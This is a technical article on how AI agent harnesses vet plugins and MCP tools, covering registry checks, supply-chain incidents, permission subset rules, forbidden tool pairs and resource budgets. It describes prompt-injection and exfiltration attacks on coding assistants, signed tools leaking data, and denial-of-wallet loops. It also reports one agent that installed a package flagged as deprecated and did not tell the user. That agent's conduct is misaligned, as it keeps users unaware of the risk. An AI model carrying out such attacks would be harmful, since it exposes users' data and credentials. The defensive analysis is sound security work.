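Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that publishers cannot change a version's metadata once that version is in the registry and must submit a new version instead. The code may still change even though the entry cannot. The registry requires a file hash only for MCPB bundles, which publishers distribute through GitHub or GitLab releases, and it leaves checking the hash to clients. For a remote server, the entry fixes only a web address.

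The registry leaves scanning to package hosts such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data, according to its current documentation. In 2025, Socket, a software security company, quoted one of the registry's maintainers as saying that code scanning and defences against tool poisoning would wait until after the first version. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume little or no moderation. The maintainers remove malware but not servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed server's metadata usually stays readable with its status set to "deleted", so a marketplace that ignores the status field could keep offering the server.

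Other catalogues check more. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which uses each record's hash as its address, so changing a record changes its address. A client can also require signed provenance before it activates anything. ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, publishes a security report for each release. The report on its *mcp-registry* skill listed no findings from static analysis, but the result from the malware scanner VirusTotal was still pending.

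### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 an attacker published three malicious versions of a memory plugin for the agent program OpenClaw, along with a malicious version of a related Python package. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, all of them contained a program that stole developers' credentials, and the plugin also exposed users' prompts. The plugin releases came from an account that had published genuine ones before, so they would have passed a check of the publisher's name. But they lacked the link to a source commit that the project's normal build process adds. A harness that required releases to come from that process would have rejected them, and so would one that had pinned version 0.1.20.

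Checking provenance would not have stopped another attack that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how an attacker used a maintainer's account to release a malicious version of an MCP package, `dforge-mcp`. The attacker rewrote the project's release instructions, and the project's own build system built and published the malicious code. The provenance record was valid and accurately listed the attacker's commit. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the release out. So would waiting a day before accepting any update, because the malicious version was the latest for less than 36 minutes.

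That attack abused npm's Trusted Publishing, which accepts a release based on the build system's identity. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in the mechanism itself. If an attacker can exploit such a flaw, a harness cannot safely treat the publisher's verified identity as proof of who released the package. The harness could still rely on a hash pinned to an earlier, reviewed release.

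*Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm that steals developers' keys and infects AI coding assistants through a fake MCP server. A harness that admitted only servers whose signatures it could verify with a key in its trust root would refuse this one, as long as the worm could not add its own key to that root.

The timing of the check can also matter. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in `mcp-remote`, a program that connects clients to remote servers. A malicious server could run commands on the user's machine by supplying a crafted address during login setup. A trust-root check would have helped only if it finished before that setup began. They also describe an attack from early 2025 in which planted files in public GitHub repositories led an assistant to extract data from private ones. The assistant's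 tools were genuine and unaltered, so no signature, pin or registry check would have caught the attack.

A genuine, unaltered tool can also be unsafe because nobody maintains it. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026), the research group Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers. In 98 per cent of those sessions, the model appears to have recalled the package's name from its training data. One of the servers, which controls a web browser, has a flaw that lets a planted instruction run any command on the machine. Its maintainers have archived the repository and will not fix the flaw there.

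Signatures don't help in this case, and a pin would only keep the flawed version in place. The harness needs to check whether anyone still maintains the package and refuse it if not. Leaving that check to the model is unreliable. In one session, the agent looked up a package, got a reply saying it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

### When the publisher is genuine and the tool leaks

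In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested tools with valid signatures that did their advertised jobs while hidden code, covered by the same signature, disclosed confidential data. They also ran the tools under a recent defence from Meta that limits which hosts a tool may contact. The defence blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted host, but in every trial a signed tool still disclosed data inside requests to an allowed host.

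The researchers' full system limits what data each run of a tool receives, regardless of who signed the tool, and they detected no disclosure in 153 attack runs. Under the defences they used for comparison, including a reduced version of their own system, 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of attack runs disclosed data.

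## Comparing requested permissions with what the agent may hold

Even a genuine plugin from a trusted publisher should not get more access than the agent that loads it. The harness can check this at admission by comparing the permissions requested in the plugin's manifest with the agent's grant. The grant is the set of permissions that the agent's owner has given it and that it may pass on to tools.

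### The subset rule

Let *R* be the set of permissions that a plugin requests, *G* the agent's grant, and *P*(*c*) the set that the organisation's policy allows for plugins of class *c*, such as exporters. The harness admits the plugin only if

*R* ⊆ *G* ∩ *P*(*c*).

Every requested permission must therefore lie within both the agent's grant and the policy. A search agent may have permission to read the whole disk, but its owner may not want any exporter to have that permission. The policy may also let exporters post to a host, but an agent that cannot post there itself cannot give an exporter permission to do so.

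Suppose the office agent may read anything under `/projects` and post to any host under `example.com`. Policy lets exporters read project folders and a shared folder of templates, and post to two hosts, `reports.example.com` and `archive.example.com`. The harness then compares two versions of the exporter:

| Version | Requested permission | Within the grant? | Within the policy for exporters? |
|---|---|---|---|
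| 1.4.0 | Read `/projects/alder` | Yes | Yes |
| 1.4.0 | Post to `reports.example.com` | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5.0 | Read `/projects/alder` | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5.0 | Post to any host | No | No |

The harness admits version 1.4.0 and refuses version 1.5.0. Version 1.5.0 requests access to "any host", which includes `files.example.net`. That host lies outside both sets, and one such host is enough to break the rule. The decision doesn't depend on which hosts the plugin would actually contact, so the harness refuses it even if the developer wrote "any host" only to save typing.

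The text of the grant doesn't mention the folder `/projects/alder`, so the harness has to treat each permission as the set of operations it allows. Comparing strings leads to mistakes because `/projects/alder-legal` starts with the same characters as `/projects/alder` but is a different folder, and `/projects/alder/../birch` leads out of the alder folder.

The grant should also leave out anything that the agent may use but not hand over. Cloud platforms already make this distinction. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that Amazon's cloud separates permission to start a virtual machine from permission to attach a particular role to it. Without this separation, someone allowed only to start machines could start one with an administrator's role and act through it.

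### Refusing, trimming or asking a person

Instead of refusing version 1.5.0, the harness could trim the plugin's request to *R* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*(*c*). The exporter could then read the alder folder and post to the two approved hosts, and the user would have a working plugin without waiting for a new release. Trimming is safe only if the harness can enforce the smaller set, and shortening the list does not by itself restrict what an ordinary package can do.

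A trimmed plugin may also fail halfway through a job, when it first needs a permission it was denied. Plugin authors could prevent this by marking each permission as required or optional, as FreeForm Harness does for services. The harness could then trim optional permissions and refuse the plugin if a required one is unavailable. When the harness can't enforce trimming, refusing the plugin is the better default, and it gives the author a reason to publish a narrower manifest.

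Some requests should go to a person. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant. Organisational policy still limits the grant, so a person can widen *G* but not *P*(*c*). The harness should therefore ask only when a request fits the policy but exceeds the grant. For example, it should ask about an exporter that also needed the shared templates, because policy allows exporters to read them but this agent currently can't. Asking about version 1.5.0 would waste the user's time or, worse, tempt them to approve something the organisation has ruled out.

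Existing systems reduce the number of questions in similar ways. According to Zhou and Zhang, Progent requires approval when a change would expand its policy. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and sends only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

### Missing declarations

A harness that treats a missing permission declaration as an empty request will admit every plugin that declares nothing, because *R* is then the empty set, which is a subset of every grant.

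Most published skills don't declare which tools they use. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces. The standard skill format has an optional field for listing tools, and 5,291 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header left it out. If the subset rule treats a missing list as an empty one, it would pass all 5,291, including any that run shell commands.

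The harness can avoid this by treating a missing declaration as unknown and refusing the plugin, or by taking the empty request literally and giving the plugin no access. It should also deny unfamiliar permissions. If a new kind of plugin requests `clipboard`, and neither the grant nor the policy mentions that permission, the subset rule already refuses the request. A harness that used a list of forbidden permissions instead would allow it.

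Zhu and Wang apply the same principle to incomplete information. If their system cannot determine a fact about a resource that its policy depends on, it must either assume a limit wide enough to cover every possibility or reject the resource. For the exporter, an unknown destination would count as "any host".

### Agent libOS: conditions that must all hold

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that sits between agents and the computer they work on. The model's tools are thin wrappers around a smaller set of basic operations, such as reading a file or contacting a registered service. The runtime checks permissions at those operations, so a badly written wrapper cannot skip the check. Zhang calls this check "admission," but the runtime repeats it for every operation, which makes it closer to a per-call check. The same conditions would also suit a decision made before a tool's first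 use.

In simplified notation, the runtime allows an operation only if

*host* ∧ *capability* ∧ *ceiling* ∧ *contract* ∧ *budget* ∧ *flow*,

where ∧ means "and". An upload by the exporter could fail any one of these conditions while meeting all the others:

| Condition | What must be true | How the upload could fail this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The operator has configured the service that the agent wants to use | Nobody has registered `reports.example.com` |
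| Capability | This agent currently holds a right to this operation on this resource | The owner withdrew the right a minute ago |
| Ceiling | The operation is within the limit for the current task, if the task has one | The task covers drafting the report but not sending it |
| Contract | The request has the form that the operation accepts | The request supplies its own password for the service |
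| Budget | Enough of each limited resource remains | The report is larger than the remaining allowance |
| Flow | The recipient may receive data this sensitive | The report contains salary figures |

Every condition must hold, so a strong result on one cannot offset a failure on another. If a harness instead added up points for a good signature, a narrow request and a popular publisher, enough points could outweigh a withdrawn right. Zhang gives an example from Git, the program developers use to track and share code. An agent may have permission to send changes to a repository but still not be allowed to send secret data there, because the runtime evaluates the sensitivity of the data separately from the right to use the repository.

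Human approval doesn't override the other conditions either. If a tool isn't in the agent's tool table, the runtime denies the call without asking anyone. An agent can switch to a different image, which is a template that fixes the agent's instructions and default tools and lists the capabilities the image requires. Listing a capability doesn't grant it, so an agent can't gain permissions by switching to an image that requires more.

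When the runtime asks for approval to write a file, the request shows the exact path, the size, a hash of the contents and whether the write would replace something. The runtime escapes special characters in the preview, so hostile text cannot add a line that looks like part of the approval screen. Each approval covers one successful write.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks that included attempts to exceed an agent's permissions. With all protections on, none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised. A simple wrapper that called tools directly let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. Zhang then removed protections one at a time. Without separate namespaces, which keep one agent's stored objects apart from another's, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. When child agents inherited all of their parent's permissions, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorised. Removing approval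 at the basic operations led to no unauthorised effects, although one task failed.

These tests support using separate namespaces and limited inheritance, but they covered only three bad effects. They don't show that all six conditions in the table are needed, since Zhang did not remove them one at a time. The tasks also followed fixed scripts, so the results show how the runtime responds to particular operations, not how often a real model would attempt them.

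### Registering a tool that the agent wrote

An agent running on Agent libOS can write its own exporter. It submits an input schema, TypeScript source code, and tests. The runtime examines the code before registering the tool. It accepts imports only from an approved list and rejects code that fetches modules from the web, loads them while running, or turns text into code with functions such as `eval`. The runtime also checks whether the agent has permission to register the tool.

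The registered tool gets no permissions of its own. It runs in Deno, a program for executing TypeScript, with access to files, the network, environment variables and other programs switched off. The tool can reach outside only through one function, which passes a named request to the runtime, and the runtime checks that request against the permissions of the agent that called the tool.

This satisfies the subset rule without a manifest. A home-made exporter can read `/projects/alder` if the agent can, and it cannot post to a host that the agent isn't allowed to contact. If the owner later withdraws the agent's access to the folder, the tool loses access at the next request. Because of the import limits, an agent that needs a PDF library from npm must do without it or find an approved substitute.

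The arrangement depends on Deno to contain the code. Zhang says it is not a formal production sandbox and that stronger deployments may need containers or small virtual machines. The arrangement also can't stop a prompt injection that gets the agent to write a tool that leaks a file to an approved host.

### Hiding a tool or rejecting its calls

When the harness refuses a plugin, or a task doesn't need it, the harness can hide the plugin's tools from the model, reject calls to them, or do both. OpenClaw, the agent program from the September attack, does neither by default. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) found that OpenClaw offered 15 tools to an agent that was summarising a document and used only one of them. The other 14 included tools for running shell commands and starting more agents.

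The AgentWarden system classifies the task from the user's first message and gives the agent a shorter list of tools, such as four for a summary. It writes the list into the agent's instructions and blocks the other tools in OpenClaw's configuration. It can't match about 12 per cent of sessions to a known task type with enough confidence, so it gives these a read-only set of tools. This is a cautious default, but read-only access can still expose payroll files or passwords if the agent can reach them.

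Hiding a tool does not always stop an agent from misusing it, because a planted instruction can name the tool and a model may remember common tool names from its training. Blocking calls to the tool covers both cases. Sidik and Rokach argue that an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not know exists, which is too strong a claim for hiding alone. Hiding still helps when several tools could do the same job. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for agent skills, tests whether models choose a more powerful skill than a request requires. A model cannot make that mistake if the harness hides the more powerful skill.

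Hiding tools also shortens the prompt. Zhang compared a short initial list with the full one on 15 pairs of runs in Agent libOS. The short list reduced the tool descriptions in the first request from 91,759 bytes to 7,649, and the average run used about a third fewer prompt tokens. The agent completed the task in all 15 runs with each list, but it needed an average of 6.6 model calls with the short list and 3.67 with the full one. The permissions were the same with both lists, because Agent libOS does not rely on hiding tools for security.

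In AgentWarden's tests, a shorter tool list helped little when the attacker could use the tools that remained. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, the attack success rate fell only from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent. In a separate run of 500 tasks, the system blocked all 70 attempts to run shell commands, but it also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

### When two permitted tools make a forbidden pair

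Suppose the office agent's grant also covers `/finance/payroll`, and someone adds a payroll plugin that reads this folder and has no network access. It and the exporter both pass the subset rule. The model can then read a salary table with the payroll plugin and paste it into the text that the exporter uploads, while both plugins stay within their manifests. Shen and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all the tools it has loaded.

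Applying the subset rule to the whole tool list doesn't help. If *R*₁ ⊆ *G* and *R*₂ ⊆ *G*, then *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ⊆ *G* as well, so any collection of tools that pass separately will also pass together. The harness needs a different kind of rule, one that can reject a set even though it accepts each member. Let *T* be the tools already admitted and Φ a test that a set of tools either passes or fails. The harness admits a new tool *t* only if *t* passes the subset rule and

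Φ(*T* ∪ {*t*}) is true.

Here Φ could reject any set in which one tool reads payroll files and another posts outside the company. The harness would then refuse whichever of the two plugins is added second. The user may care more about the second plugin than the first, so a good refusal would name the plugin that conflicts with it and offer to remove that one.

Zhu and Wang develop this kind of test for things that agents acquire while working, such as accounts, credentials, cloud machines and other agents. They exclude ordinary tool installation unless it creates something of this sort. The exporter would fall within their scope if installing it opened an account with the reporting service, and the method would also suit a tool list. It has three main steps after the agent obtains something new:

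1. **Quarantine.** An intermediary program, the broker, holds the new resource where the agent cannot use it.
2. **Resolve.** The system finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do. An agent may have requested a read-only machine and received one with an administrator's credentials.
3. **Activate.** The system adds the resource to a model of everything already active under the same authority and tests the result. Only a resource that passes becomes usable.

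The system repeats the test on current data and activates the tool or plugin in a single transaction. Otherwise the payroll plugin and the exporter could arrive at the same time, each pass the test against a list that lacked the other, and both become active.

The test itself is what Zhu and Wang call an acquisition envelope. One of their examples lets an agent's beneficiary hold either a capability to read sensitive data or a capability to publish externally, but not both. They require every envelope to be downward closed. If an arrangement *H*₂ passes and *H*₁ results from removing or narrowing something in *H*₂, then *H*₁ must pass too:

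Φ(*H*₂) and *H*₁ ≼ *H*₂ imply Φ(*H*₁).

An operator can therefore always withdraw a tool without making the remaining set unacceptable. A rule requiring a logging plugin alongside the exporter would violate the condition, because removing the logger would make a passing set fail. Zhu and Wang use a separate test for what a task needs.

They also prove that checking each part of a permission separately can lose the connection between the parts. Suppose policy allows project files to go to `reports.example.com` and payroll files to go to `bank.example.com`. A harness that stores this as one list of allowed folders and one list of allowed hosts will also let payroll files go to `reports.example.com`. To prevent this, the harness has to store each permitted pair of folder and host.

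Splitting the acquisitions between several grants does not avoid the test. If the same issuer gives the same controlling party two grants under one version of the policy, the system counts everything held under both.

In tests, Zhu and Wang's reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A further 18 cases used real containers, isolated environments for running software. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The researchers chose these cases themselves, so the results show that the software follows its rules, but not that operators will write good ones. The proofs apply only if the agent must acquire and use resources through the broker, which isn't true of an agent with an unrestricted command line.

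Writing Φ is probably the hard part. The exporter by itself both reads confidential project files and sends them to another machine, so a blanket ban on doing both would block it even if the agent had no other tools. A usable rule has to specify which data may go to which recipients, and somebody has to keep it current.

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel (2009) built a simpler version for Android, called Kirin. It checked an app at installation by comparing the security settings bundled with it against rules for dangerous combinations. Such a rule might block an app that can record sound, detect phone calls and use the internet, because together these let it eavesdrop. The researchers used Kirin to check 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android Market and found five that implemented dangerous functions and that users should install only with extreme caution.

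Kirin is a useful precedent because it found real problems from apps' declarations alone. But Android enforced its permissions, so an app's declaration limited what the app could do, while declarations don't limit most plugins that run as ordinary programs. Kirin also checked for combinations within one app, whereas an agent's harness has to check across the tool list because the model can pass data from any tool to any other.

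### How fine permissions should be

If the only available permission is `network`, the exporter's author can easily declare it and a reviewer can easily understand it, but the exporter may then contact any host on the internet. Permissions for single folders and hosts match what the exporter needs much more closely, but the author must update the manifest whenever the plugin needs something new, and the reviewer has more to read. Android at one point had about 130 permissions, more than ordinary users could be expected to understand.

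*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions developers granted with those needed in 789 serverless applications, which are built from small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. The applications needed 1,896 permissions in total, according to the researchers' analysis tool, but their developers had granted 538,390, about 284 times as many. Most of the excess came from wildcards, such as "any action on any table". Applications with wildcards did not need 98.69 per cent of their permissions, compared with 61.78 per cent for those without. The excess fell to 41.35 per cent where developers had written a separate policy for each function, but only 52 applications did so. Although the study did not cover agent tools, plugin authors have the same reasons to choose broad permissions.

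One way to reduce the burden is to separate the permissions a plugin might ever need from those it needs now. *SkillGuard* (2026) gives each skill a declared pool of permissions and a narrower scope for the current task. The exporter's pool could include every project folder, while its scope includes only `/projects/alder` when the agent is reporting on that project. The plugin's author writes the pool once, and a reviewer can examine it without knowing each future task.

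A narrower scope is useful because the right amount of access depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of a skill that analyses a code repository, gathers information about the user's machine and sends a report to a configured address. All of this is appropriate if the user requested it, but excessive if the user wanted only the analysis.

Someone still has to choose the scope for each task, and models can't yet do this reliably. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites the AuthBench benchmark, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't. It also cites evidence that models give the agents working under them too much access to shared workspaces. A harness could let the model propose a scope and then apply the subset rule to it. Unneeded permissions would then at least stay within the grant and the policy, and missing ones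 would show up as failed calls.

### Evidence on over-requesting

Most MCP servers and skills make no formal permission request, so it is hard to measure how often they request too much. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, instead analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications. They found network functions in 1,438 servers and functions that use system resources in 1,237. Less popular plugins often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations. These figures cover what the code can use, whether or not it needs to. Li and colleagues warn that any plugin can inherit broad privileges with little isolation or oversight.

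Shen and colleagues describe how excess permissions build up. An operator may give a file tool the whole home directory when it needs one project folder. A server requests more permissions as it gains features, and its developers don't remove a feature's permissions when they retire it. A harness that applies the subset rule only to newly requested permissions would miss this excess, so it should recheck the full list for each new version.

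Pandey and colleagues, who provide the most detailed figures on skills, found evidence that half of the 6,309 listings could run shell commands. They also found evidence that 35 per cent could read files, 31 per cent could write files, 31 per cent could use the network, and 13 per cent could access credentials. These figures are estimates because a language model inferred the capabilities from each skill's files. The sample also deliberately excluded the most popular skills and the unused ones.

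Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills found that developers mostly requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues found the reverse among agent skills, where developers who listed any tools more often listed too few than too many. The researchers attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app could use only the permissions it requested, so developers had a reason to request extra ones. In at least one major agent, a skill can use tools that are not on its list, and the list only turns off confirmation prompts for the tools it names. If harnesses began to enforce the list, skill developers would probably start to over-request as Android developers did, and the subset rule would then refuse many more requests.

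## Checking a new tool against a resource budget

A plugin can pass the subset rule and still need more memory than the machine has free. A resource budget limits how much a tool may do within its permissions.

### What a tool uses up

Five resources matter most for agents:

| Resource | Usual measure | Does it come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | MB in use at one time | Yes, when the tool exits |
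| Processor time | Seconds, or a share of a processor | A share does, but seconds don't |
| Calls | Number of tool calls or model calls | No |
| Model tokens | Short pieces of text that the model reads or writes | No, although the space they take up in a conversation can |
| Money | Dollars | No |

The last column affects how the harness counts each resource. For memory, it has to track only how much all the tools hold at once, but it has to add up the money spent over the whole job. It also has to check each resource separately, because spare memory can't make up for a lack of money. Zhang's Agent libOS counts several more resources, including bytes read from files and bytes exchanged with MCP servers, and counts each use against the agent and every agent above it.

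Agents without such limits can run up large bills. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan searched for failures of this kind, so the reports show that they recur but not how common they are.

An attacker can also cause overspending, an attack that Shen and colleagues call denial of wallet. In one of their examples, a prompt asks the agent to summarise a document, write a new document from the summary, and keep repeating these steps until told to stop. Each step is cheap, so only a limit on total spending would end the loop.

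### The cost of a tool's description

A tool uses tokens even if the agent never calls it. A language model retains nothing between requests, so, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) explains, an MCP harness must send the whole tool catalogue again each time. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives the cost of a conversation as

*K* × (*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ*ₙ),

where *K* is the number of turns and *τ*ᵢ is the length of tool *i*'s definition in tokens. With 120 tools of 395 tokens each and 30 turns, this comes to about 1.42 million tokens. That figure is a calculation from assumed values, not a measurement. A widely quoted claim that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens as equivalent command-line tools also needs caution. According to *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, it comes from a practitioners' benchmark without peer review, and the people who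 ran the benchmark attribute the result to large catalogues and many calls.

Descriptions also take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose first version included every external tool's schema, which filled up to 40 per cent of the window before the user's first message. The later version starts with none of them and gives the model a search function, so only the schemas of the tools it finds take up space.

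The harness can count the tokens in a tool's description before admitting the tool, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's estimate. If the exporter's description takes 400 tokens, it will use 12,000 over 30 turns, even if the agent exports only one report. The harness can't measure the exporter's memory use this way, because that depends on what the code does.

### The budget rule

Let *C* be the machine's capacity, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the amounts reserved for tools already admitted, and *d* the new tool's request. The harness admits the new tool only if

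*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ + *d* ≤ *C*.

Suppose the capacity is 1,000 MB and the harness has already reserved 650 MB. The exporter asks for the 300 MB in its manifest, and another tool later asks for 100 MB:

| Request | Already reserved | New total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter, 300 MB | 650 MB | 950 MB | Admit |
| Later tool, 100 MB | 950 MB | 1,050 MB | Refuse |

The harness could also defer the second request until another tool releases 50 MB.

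Suppose the exporter actually uses 500 MB and the other tools use everything they reserved. The total is 650 + 500 = 1,150 MB, which is 150 MB too much, although the harness applied the rule correctly both times. The rule limits the sum of the reservations, so actual use stays within the budget only if every tool stays within its reservation or the others leave enough unused to cover the excess. If the other tools were using only 450 MB, the total would be 950 MB and nobody would notice that the exporter's figure was wrong.

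When memory runs out, the operating system may move some of it to disk, which slows everything down, or kill a process. That process could be a tool that stayed within its reservation rather than the exporter.

The harness must also decide how long to hold a reservation. An exporter that runs continuously as a server needs its 300 MB the whole time, but one that starts for each report needs it only during the export. For the second kind, the harness can check at admission only that 300 MB could fit, and must reserve the memory at each call. In Agent libOS, Zhang distinguishes a preflight check, which rejects an operation that cannot fit but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which holds the amount until the operation ends.

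### Older versions in networks and Kubernetes

Network engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they designed ways for applications such as video calls to reserve internet capacity. In the Integrated Services design, an application declares its traffic as an average rate *r* and a burst size *b*. It may then send at most *rt* + *b* in any period of *t* seconds. Routers along the path accept the reservation only if they have enough spare capacity.

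The network then polices the call by measuring what the application sends. If the application declared 2 megabits per second and sends 10, the network can drop the excess or handle it as ordinary traffic without a reservation. Without policing, the excess could crowd out calls from applications that declared their traffic accurately.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, also separates the two jobs. Each container can declare a request and a limit. The scheduler places a container on a machine only if its request fits alongside the requests of the containers already there, even if those containers are using much less. The limit applies while the container runs. A container that tries to exceed its processor limit runs more slowly, and the operating system can kill one that exceeds its memory limit. An administrator can also set a quota on the total that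 one team's containers may request, and Kubernetes checks the quota when somebody creates a new container.

The request and the limit don't have to match. If both are 300 MB, an exporter that tries to use 500 MB will fail, and the total will stay within 950 MB. If the request is 300 MB and the limit is 500 MB, the scheduler will still admit the exporter based on its request, but the total could reach 1,150 MB. Operators sometimes accept this risk because most programs rarely need their maximum. To get a firm bound on the total, they have to enforce the same number they used for admission.

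Services that run code for agents offer similar settings. As Wang and Shi (2026) note in *SkillEffect*, Modal requests 128 MiB for each sandbox by default and lets customers add a hard limit. (A MiB is about 5 per cent larger than a MB, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.)

Enforcing a memory budget without admission control would keep the machine running but would often stop tools in the middle of a job. *MemMux* (2026) tested enforcement with admission control, using 12 coding agents that together needed about 18 GiB on a machine with 15.3 GiB. Without a budget, all 12 ran, filled the memory and pushed about 2 GiB onto disk. With an enforced budget of 7,500 MiB, memory use peaked at 7,479 MiB and nothing went to disk, but at most about five agents could run at once. The test did not measure how much longer the whole job took, so it doesn't show whether the waiting was worth it.

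### Correcting the declared figure

A harness can also replace the author's figure with a better estimate. The scheduler in *ToolSched* (2026) starts from the demand the agent declares, corrects it using past measurements, and makes a command wait if the memory isn't available. If earlier runs of the exporter had reached 500 MB, a harness using this method would make it wait while 650 MB was already reserved.

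*TenonAgent* (2026) predicts average memory, peak memory and the risk of unusually heavy use separately. It checks a new tool against its record of reservations and the machine's physical memory. Checking physical memory would help if the exporter were already using 500 MB. A new tool asking for 40 MB would bring the recorded reservations to 990 MB, which is within the budget, but the machine would have no room for it.

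A cruder method is to guess how much memory a call needs from the kind of call it is. *TideSand* (2026) includes a version of an earlier system, AgentCgroup, that allows 256 MiB for file tools and light shell commands, 1 GiB for package downloads and the sandbox's full limit for everything else. This version slows a call that exceeds its allowance and raises the allowance after 30 seconds of slowing.

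Past measurements are least useful at admission, when the harness may never have run the tool. A cautious harness could reserve a large amount for the first few runs and reduce the reservation later, while keeping a hard limit in case the tool's needs grow.

### Lending a budget to other agents

An agent often starts other agents to do part of its work. If each new agent received a fresh budget, the parent agent could escape its own limit by starting more. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a parent must lend its children part of its own budget, counted in model calls. The harness refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left.

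Let *L* be the parent's limit, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the limits of the children it lends to, and *a* the amount it still has available afterwards. L3M guarantees that

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ + *a* ≤ *L*.

A parent with a limit of 100 calls might lend 40 to one child, lend 25 to another, and keep 35, for a total of 100. If it had already used 10 calls, it would keep only 25, and the total would be 90.

Eisenach and colleagues proved the inequality in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proof covers one batch of loans, not a whole run in which agents repeatedly borrow, use and return calls. To extend it, they would have to show that every later loan, return and update preserves the bound. For example, when a child retires and its loan goes back to the parent, the harness must not give back calls the child has already made. A call with a very long prompt also counts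 the same as one with a short prompt, and the budget doesn't limit how much memory a tool uses.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) has a theorem about resource use across a tree of agents. If every agent's own use plus the budgets it gives its children fits within its budget, the whole tree cannot use more than the top agent was given, however often the agents retry. If the system has a plan of which agents will exist, it can check the tree before the first model call. The result depends on stated assumptions and on software that keeps each agent's own use within its budget.

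This kind of inequality also requires every amount to be zero or more. *Concordat* (2026) describes a library whose version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. A parent with 100 calls could lend −10 and end up with 110, and the sum would still be 100. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. L3M avoids the problem by storing its budgets as natural numbers, which cannot be negative.

Timing can cause a subtler failure. In an example from *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a coordinator gives a worker one unit of budget, gets no reply, treats the worker as dead and takes the unit back. But the worker was only slow, and it later finishes the job. The coordinator and the worker can therefore both spend the same unit, even though the original allocation was within the limit.

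Operators can keep a reserve to absorb some errors. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the total budget for coordination and unexpected costs, and returning finished agents' unused budget to a shared pool. A reserve would cover an occasional double payment but not repeated ones.

### Requests that arrive together

Like the rule against forbidden pairs of tools, a budget check can fail when two requests arrive at the same time. Suppose the harness has reserved 650 MB when the exporter and a chart plugin each ask for 300 MB. If it checks both requests before recording either reservation, each seems to fit because it would bring the total to only 950 MB. The harness then admits both, which brings the total to 1,250 MB and exceeds the budget.

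Khan reproduced this with a spending budget. Three agents shared 60 units, and each needed a model call that cost 23. Each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. While the first agent waited for a reply, the other two checked the budget and still saw all 60 units available. In all 30 trials, all three agents made their calls and spent a total of 69 units.

Khan then changed the program so that each agent had to reserve an estimated 31 units before its call. A lock let only one agent change the budget at a time. Two reservations would have exceeded the budget at 62 units, so only one agent ran, and total use stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. Khan's trials show how the failure happens, but the settings made them nearly identical, so they don't show how often it would happen in practice.

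Khan's fix can block calls that the budget could have covered. Two calls at 23 units each would have fitted within 60, but the higher estimate kept the second one out. Across a larger set of calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was only 2.51 times. Counting the exact tokens beforehand reduced this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Some reasoning models are harder to budget for because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output doesn't limit.

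### Reserve, admit, reconcile

Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, sets out a fuller procedure in an individual draft submitted to the IETF. A shared record, the store, tracks how much of a budget agents have consumed and how much they have reserved, so that

*remaining* = *total* − *consumed* − *reserved*.

Suppose the agent has spent $12 of its $20 budget, and the exporter now uses a delivery service that charges $5 per report.

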